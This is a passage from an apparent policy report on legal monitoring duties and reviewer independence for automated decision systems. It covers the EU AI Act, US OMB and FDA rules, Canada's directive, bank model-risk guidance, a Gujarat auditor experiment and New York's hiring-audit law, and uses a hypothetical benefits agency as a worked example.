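Most of the monitoring described so far is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act will make part of it compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. The United States and Canada have rules for the AI their own governments use, and the FDA regulates AI in medical devices.

### How the EU divides the work

Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. The hypothetical benefits agency's scoring system would therefore probably count as high-risk.

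*Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether the system still meets the act's requirements. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan and should keep it proportionate to the risks.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the system in daily use, following the provider's instructions, and to pass relevant information back to the provider. If the deployer suspects that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the system and, "without undue delay", inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act.

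The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. If an agency kept only this minimum and discovered in January that a faulty update had run from the previous April to June, it would already have deleted all the logs it needed as evidence. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so an agency whose investigations take a year should keep its logs longer than six months.

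Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, overrule its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with enough competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, although planting known errors would measure this with little effort.

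#### Serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authority.

| Incident | Provider's deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

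The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, the provider must tell the authorities beforehand. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

These deadlines start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for authorities, but they can warn only of faults that somebody has already noticed. OxRec gave wrong scores for about seven years before the Dutch inspectors warned the probation organisations, and a 15-day deadline would not have shortened that period.

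*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the act as vague about when an incident is serious enough to report. The European Commission had to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but it published only a draft, on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### The 2026 amendment

Most of these duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), which moved the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

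The postponement covers Articles 14 and 26 but not Article 73, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists as starting on 2 August 2026. Article 73 may have little practical effect at first, because the article that defines high-risk systems is also postponed. A provider could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

The amendment also changed the rules on monitoring plans. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* shows the old and new wording together. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, a deadline that passed before the amendment. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start. Plans are still compulsory. According to the preamble, providers can now fit their monitoring to their own organisation. However, regulators will also find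 it harder to compare plans.

If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but private companies have no final deadline.

This exemption deals poorly with drift, because a model can become inaccurate without any change to its design. A lender could introduce a credit model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged for ten years and never come under the monitoring rules, even if rising rents had made its predictions badly wrong. The exemption also gives providers a reason to postpone a redesign. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change of design.

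### US federal agencies

The main US rules are in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, safety, or access to credit and government services.

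Agencies must test high-impact systems and have people review them periodically, "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data and the context of use, so it should cover most kinds of drift. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. They must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. In July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement for M-25-21. In a further memorandum from December 2025, OMB tells agencies to obtain more documents from AI vendors, including test scores, and a way for users to send feedback. The December memorandum expires after two years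 unless OMB extends it, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

The monitoring duty covers a small share of federal AI. Caputo cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445, or 12%, as high-impact. That classification depends heavily on how agencies interpret "principal basis". In August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That reading is risky because an official who sees a score before deciding may simply follow it, making the score the real basis for the decision even if the official signs the form.

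An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the rules for a particular system if following them would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, renew it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency normally publishes a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

The Department of Homeland Security has gone further with a directive, in force since September 2026, that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses (FedScoop, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date. The waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should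 apply if the officer waives monitoring for a high-impact system. Bowman's objection is stronger for the department's own bans, such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance.

### Canada

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government has revised several times, binds federal departments. Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

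After launch, the department must monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule, looking for unintended results and checking that decisions comply with the legislation behind the programme. Neither the EU articles nor M-25-21 explicitly requires the compliance check, which is the one most likely to have exposed the unlawful cancellations in Australia.

### Medical devices in the United States

For medical devices, the FDA relies mainly on reports of harm. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer.

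These rules are better suited to a pump that stops working than to a model that drifts. If a sepsis model that used to catch 60 of every 100 cases now catches 50, ten more of those patients go without an alert. Each looks like a case the model could have missed before, so no doctor has an obvious malfunction to report.

The FDA has addressed drift mostly through guidance, which does not bind manufacturers. Draft guidance from January 2025 encouraged them to describe in their applications how they would monitor an AI device's performance. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to detect drift in devices already in use. A manufacturer can obtain advance approval for specified updates through a "predetermined change control plan", which makes it quicker to retrain a drifting model once someone has noticed the drift.

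### Applying the rules to the benefits agency

Suppose the benefits agency is in the EU and the year is 2031, when all the new dates have passed. In April its provider released an update that inflated the scores of self-employed people. By June the high band had grown from 10% to 17% of claims, and the agency was suspending payment on every high-band claim.

| Date | What happens | Duty |
|---|---|---|
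| 1 July | An analyst notices the rise | The agency has to monitor the system, but Article 26 sets no deadline for explaining the rise |
| 3 July | A replay shows that the update caused most of it | If people's rights may be at risk, the agency stops using the system and tells the provider and the authority without undue delay |
| 10 July | Staff find that households unlawfully lost payments | If this is a serious incident, the agency immediately tells the provider, then the authority |
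| 25 July | | Last day for the provider's report |
| 1 August | | Last day for the authority to act on a report that arrived on 25 July |

The provider should have noticed the shift too, since Article 72 requires it to analyse performance data. But the act sets no deadline for either organisation to notice a fault, so both could miss this one for three months without breaking any stated time limit.

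It is also debatable whether this is a serious incident, because lost income alone is not on the list. The agency would have to conclude that the suspensions breached an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights, for example in data protection or equality law. Since the provider can file an incomplete report, it would be sensible to report first and settle the legal question later.

A US federal agency would have to detect the same change and stop using the system if it no longer complied. M-25-21 requires agencies to report a waiver to OMB within 30 days but sets no deadline for reporting a fault. In Canada, the department would set its own monitoring schedule.

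The households could easily never learn about the fault. Article 26 entitles them to know that the agency uses a high-risk system, but none of the EU articles described here requires anyone to tell them about the fault. M-25-21 requires agencies to offer a human review and an appeal where appropriate, but these are of limited use to people who do not know that anything went wrong.

### What the rules leave undefined

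Neither the EU articles nor M-25-21 specifies how much drift matters, how to measure it or how often to check for it. An agency could choose the customary alarm level for the population stability index in good faith, follow its plan exactly and still ignore that its high band had grown from 10% to 17%.

A single legal threshold would not solve this, because no fixed level suits both small and large samples. A regulator could instead require every monitoring plan to state the smallest harmful change it would detect and the expected delay before detection. For the agency's audits, that would be a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, detected after three to four months. Outsiders could then debate whether that is good enough. The Commission still has time to add fields for these figures to its 2027 template.

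The rules probably do not cover some of the failures described earlier. The EU's definition of AI covers software that "infers" how to produce its output, and M-25-21 excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so the Australian cancellation software would probably be exempt from both. OxRec is more likely to come under M-25-21, because its formula came from data and the memorandum does not let agencies exclude a system for being too simple. Canada's directive would have covered the Australian cancellations from April 2022, but only a department that had understood the change in the law would have known that it applied.

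#### Information that the provider lacks

Neither the provider nor the agency can easily explain a shift alone. The provider knows what an update changed and can compare the agency with its other customers. The agency has the investigators' findings, the complaints and the cases where officials overruled the score. Under Article 72, the provider analyses data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant". A provider could therefore have a thorough monitoring plan but no outcome labels to use in it.

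The agency's monitoring also depends on the provider's instructions. If these require checks only for missing records and system outages, the agency could follow them and never compare error rates between groups. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes deployers who regard the whole subject as the vendor's job. This is one compliance adviser's experience, but the wording of the act makes the mistake understandable.

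A contract can fill much of this gap. The agency could agree to send the provider a monthly file of audit results and overruled scores, and the provider could agree to give notice of every update. This is harder in policing, because the act exempts sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities from these monitoring duties. As a result, providers may learn the least about systems whose errors can lead to wrongful detention.

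### Whether monitoring costs less than lawsuits

Monitoring is expensive, but one argument for requiring it is that lawsuits cost more. Caputo argues that an agency can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The benefits agency's audits and recalculations take about 228 hours a month, or 1.4 minutes for each of its 10,000 claims. If an appeal takes an official three hours, this work saves as much time as it takes in any month when it prevents 76 appeals. However, the agency can reuse an evaluation only until the software or the claimants change, so it saves less on a system that needs frequent updates.

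Whether monitoring saves money on lawsuits depends on two numbers that few agencies know. Suppose monitoring costs €150,000 a year, and a fault that ends in court costs the agency €2 million more than one its staff catch early. Monitoring then saves money if it prevents at least one such case every 13 years.

The Australian case leaves the question open. Most of what the government repaid was money people should have received anyway, so it is not an extra cost of finding the fault late. The extra costs include lawyers, reviewers and part of Deloitte's fee. Also, no lawsuit exposed either fault.

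Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that audit their AI against set standards, which would give agencies a further incentive to audit. The standards would have to include the law that the system applies, not only the agency's own business rules.

The comparison also leaves out the people who bear most of the cost. A household that loses four weeks' income may borrow money or fall behind on rent, and very few sue. Because these losses never appear in the agency's accounts, it may find it cheaper not to look for faults if it considers only its own budget. This is a better reason to make monitoring a legal duty than any saving on lawsuits.

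## Keeping reviewers independent

A legal duty to monitor a system achieves little if the people monitoring it can lose a job or a contract for reporting a fault. The benefits agency's auditors work for the managers who bought the scoring system. If the auditors find that it misses more than a third of incorrect claims, those managers have to explain the purchase.

### What independence consists of

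A reviewer who is free from pressure in one respect can still be exposed to it in others, so it helps to ask who holds each power that affects a review.

| Power | How someone could use it to weaken a review | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the reviewer | Managers pick a firm known for mild reports | An outside body or a random draw makes the choice |
| Paying the reviewer | The fee is too low to cover the work | A fixed, adequate fee from a central fund |
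| Dismissing the reviewer | Next year's contract depends on this year's findings | A fixed term that the client cannot end or renew |
| Controlling the data | The reviewer sees only files that the project team selected | Direct access to the logs |
| Publishing the findings | The agency keeps the report confidential | The reviewer may publish after a set period |
| Acting on the findings | Nobody has to respond | A deadline for a repair or a public explanation |

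Australia's employment department chose Deloitte to review its compliance system, paid the fee and received the report. The department published the report, which allowed an outside researcher to notice the false references in it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could criticise the department's compensation rules as unfair, but the department still decided whom to compensate.

Reviewers' independence depends partly on who controls the data they see, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the benefits agency lets an outside auditor draw 450 files at random, but only from claims with complete records. If a broken data feed causes both missing records and wrong scores, even an honest, well-paid auditor will never see the affected claims.

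### Effective challenge in banks

US bank regulators have tried to keep reviewers independent when they work for the same organisation as the developers. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) relies on "effective challenge", critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have stronger incentives to criticise when they are separate from the developers and when their pay rewards good reviews. They need the technical competence to find faults. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and the support of senior managers. For example, a statistician may prove that a credit model understates risk, but this will change little if the report goes only to a sales director whose bonus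 depends on the number of loans.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017. In its edition, it advises banks to seek criticism from outside the business line that uses a model, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a sales manager will complain when the model rejects good customers but may say nothing when it approves bad ones.

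In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the two documents in detail.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, sufficient independence and organisational standing |
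| Validators | Generally people who did not develop the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters, rather than the organisational structure |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Internal audit | Should assess the whole framework | If a bank uses it for this purpose, generally assesses whether practices are rigorous and effective |
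| Board of directors | Approves the policies and reviews them every year | No specific duties |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Legal status | Not binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | No enforceable standards, and no criticism from supervisors for departing from it |

SR 26-2's emphasis on rigour is only partly new, because SR 11-7 also judged validation by the quality of the criticism and by what the bank did about it. The bigger change is that SR 26-2 drops the description of validators as people with no stake in the result, although it still mentions conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely.

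SR 26-2 leaves banks to govern generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) under their general risk management. If a bank uses a language model to check the decisions of a conventional credit model, the guidance therefore covers the credit model but not the language model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

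### The argument over flexibility

Banks had complained about the old guidance for some time. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, objected that supervisors' inconsistent interpretations of it made it harder for banks to adopt AI. Davis Polk's *Visual memo*, from another law firm, reports a widespread view that the guidance was too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas.

A uniform annual review can also waste effort. Suppose a bank has 200 models and spends 80 hours a year reviewing each, a total of 16,000 hours. If only 40 could do serious damage, the bank could spend 200 hours on each of those and 20 on each of the others. That would take 11,200 hours and give the dangerous models two and a half times as much review time. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that the new guidance recognises the risk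 of not using models. If approval is slow enough, a bank may keep using an inaccurate old model because replacing it is too much trouble.

The critics worry mainly about what happens inside the bank. Compliance Podcast Network's *Compliance into the Weeds* argues that compliance staff and internal auditors have lost leverage over management, and this seems right. Effective challenge depends on influence, which came partly from outside expectations. In 2025 a validator could tell a reluctant manager that the bank's supervisors expected a review every year. Now the validator has to persuade the manager without that support. The podcast also contrasts 109 pages of earlier OCC guidance with the new 12, which exaggerates the cut to SR 11-7 itself, since that took up about 18 pages in one regulator's edition. Most of the 109 pages were presumably the OCC's handbook on the subject, which it withdrew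 on the same day.

Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but criticizes the regulators for removing it without a replacement.

Banks also decide for themselves which models are important enough for close review, and SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. If a model wrongly refuses a few hundred small loans, the bank might lose almost nothing and could reasonably class the model as immaterial, even though the refusals matter to the applicants.

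The new guidance is less than eight months old, so it is too early to know whether banks catch fewer faults under it. Dropping the annual review of every model seems sensible, but it is less clear what banks gain from vaguer expectations about who reviews the models. A supervisor can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to developers, but has to repeat some of the validators' work to judge its rigour.

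### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to appoint and pay reviewers comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting factories there had to submit an audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, but the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

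The team randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts.

1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

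A 20% check is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor invented ten readings and the engineers selected each reading independently with a 20% probability, they had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one of the invented readings.

The old system produced largely fictional results. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. The table compares the two systems near the end of the second year.

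| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants in the new one. This suggests that the new system changed how firms behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

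In response, the factories polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than factories under the old system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the analysis caps extreme readings.

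The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The regulator ordered a power cut or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly above the limit.

The team tested the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at every plant in the new system at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. The parts probably also depend on one another. An auditor chosen at random still cannot do the work if the fee is below its cost, and can take a bribe even when paid well if nobody repeats the readings.

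Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. According to J-PAL, the regulator introduced software in 2015 that randomly assigns auditors across the state.

### How far the experiment applies to software

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors, but in every market they knew of, the audited organisation hired its auditor directly. The same conflict of interest arises when a software provider or its customer picks the auditor.

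Repeat checks could work even better for software, because a logged decision does not change and a second auditor can recalculate the same one. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, so even an honest reading will differ from a repeat ten days later. The benefits agency's plan already has a second person read 90 of the 450 audited files each month, the same 20% share as in Gujarat. That person should judge the files without relying on the first auditor's software, since automated reviewers tend to make the same errors.

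Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to transfer from Gujarat's pollution audits, where each pollutant had a numerical limit and a standard way to measure it. A benefit payment also has one right answer, so an auditor could earn a bonus for calculating it correctly. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a claim looked suspicious or which groups a fairness test should compare. If the bonus depended on agreeing with the second auditor, the first would have a reason to guess what the second will think.

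A software auditor may also need weeks to learn a client's system, whereas the pollution auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about the client is expensive. A non-renewable three-year term would spread that cost and give the auditor less reason to please the client.

The largest doubt is whether honest reports about software would lead to penalties. Factories cleaned up when honest reports were likely to bring serious consequences, but a software regulator may not even read the reports.

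### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain software to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the software.

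The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not reveal that the software rejects older or disabled applicants. Employers have to publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

The city therefore protected publication but let the employer choose and pay the auditor. Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. The law covers software only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the software's output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that gives the software and an interview equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders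 are unlikely to find out how it weighs them in practice.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an examination of the city's enforcement of the law over its first two years and judged it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. City staff had not used their own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

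The 17 problems are only potential violations, and one company may account for several. Actual non-compliance could also be much higher, because the 32 companies had all published an audit. The sample left out employers that ignored the law entirely.

Timko and Schmidt describe the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm offers such audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of technical experts. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about.

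That refusal undermines the department's claim about compliance. If most complaints get lost and staff do not search for violations, the department would see little evidence of non-compliance whether it was rare or common. An employer can owe up to $1,500 per violation per day, or more than $500,000 for a violation that lasts a year, but the fine matters only if somebody detects the violation.

The city has a similar weakness in overseeing its own AI. A separate state audit criticised it for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

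### Outside audits of large AI developers

Governments have begun to seek outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, agreed under a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard.

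Outside scrutiny can reveal faults that a developer has missed. In 2026, for example, outside testers found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its own AI agents. But under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

### Internal teams, paid auditors, inspectorates and courts

No single kind of reviewer has good access, enough expertise, low costs and freedom from pressure.

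| Reviewer | Access | Expertise | Cost | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Daily access to logs and staff | Knows the system well, but may share its developers' assumptions | About one and a half posts at the benefits agency, plus specialists | High, because managers control careers |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Can bring in specialists, but has to learn the system | A fee for each audit | High if the client chooses and renews the auditor |
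| Inspectorate | Often has legal power to demand programs and documents | Can compare many organisations, but may struggle to recruit engineers | Public money, with long and infrequent inspections | Low from the agency, but ministers may control its budget |
| Court | Can order disclosure once somebody sues | Strong on law, reliant on expert witnesses for software | High for both sides, and slow | Lowest |

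An internal team can find faults much sooner than an outside inspectorate. Suppose an inspectorate oversees 60 agencies and can inspect 12 a year, so it visits each one every five years. A fault that starts at a random time will last two and a half years, on average, before the next inspection. If it affects 2% of the benefits agency's 10,000 monthly claims, about 6,000 decisions will be wrong by then. An internal team that recalculates 150 random decisions a month has a 95% chance of finding an affected claim in the first month, after about 200 wrong decisions.

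An internal team may never find a fault if it relies on the same mistaken rule as the software or if its managers prefer not to look. The Dutch justice inspectorate found errors in the OxRec risk tool that three probation organisations had missed for about seven years. A paid auditor could have done the same calculations, but only if one of the organisations had thought to commission them.

Courts are the weakest of the four at detecting faults because they have to wait for someone to sue, and people rarely sue over a fault they do not know about. But a court can order an agency to act, while an ombudsman may only be able to recommend action.

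The benefits agency could combine these forms at modest cost. Its own team would continue the monthly checks. An inspectorate would pick an outside auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, pay the firm from a levy on all the agencies it oversees, and have it repeat 20% of the team's work. That is 90 of the 450 files, at 15 minutes each, and 30 of the 150 recalculations, at ten minutes each:

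90 × 0.25 + 30 × 0.17 ≈ 28 hours a month.

The firm would send its findings to the agency and the inspectorate on the same day and publish them after 60 days, with the agency's response. The agency could not then end the contract or suppress the report, and people who had lost money could use the published findings in court. The weak point is the list of qualified firms. If it has only two names, a random draw changes little, and both firms may also hope for consulting work from the agencies they audit.

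### Relying on the supplier's monitoring tools

An independent reviewer can still reach the wrong conclusion if all the figures come from the company that sold the system. Providers often include a monitoring screen with their software, and a small organisation may have no other monitoring. The provider then chooses the measures, the baseline and the level at which the screen turns red.

A provider's results can mislead even if nobody there is dishonest. Suppose the benefits agency's provider reports the share of incorrect claims that the system catches, and its tool counts every uninvestigated claim as correct. Investigators found 300 incorrect claims in the high band, so the tool would report that the system caught 300 out of 300, or 100%. The agency's random audit put the true share at about 62.5%.

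A provider's tool can also share a fault with the system it monitors. If the system mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay and the tool reads incomes after that conversion, the tool will report that many claimants have become poorer. A provider that rewrites its tool can change how "accuracy" is defined from one month to the next, and the agency may not notice because the chart still shows a smooth line.

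SR 26-2 expects banks to understand a vendor's model, have it validated and compare its results with real outcomes, even if they never see the code. Sullivan & Cromwell note that, unlike SR 11-7, it does not explicitly ask for a contingency plan in case the vendor fails. An agency whose monitoring history exists only in the provider's system has a similar problem, because it would lose its baseline along with the software if it changed providers. That makes it harder to leave a provider whose system has got worse.

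The agency can protect itself by writing terms into the contract before it buys the system. It needs a copy of the raw logs in a format its staff can read without the provider's software, and notice of every update and every change to how the tool calculates its measures. It also needs permission to give the logs to an outside auditor and to publish the auditor's findings, since a confidentiality clause could otherwise prevent both.

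Staff can then recalculate one of the provider's headline figures from the logs each month. They can also test the tool by dividing the incomes in 200 of 1,000 old claims by four and running all 1,000 through a test copy of the system. If the tool shows no warning, the agency cannot rely on it to report a broken data feed.
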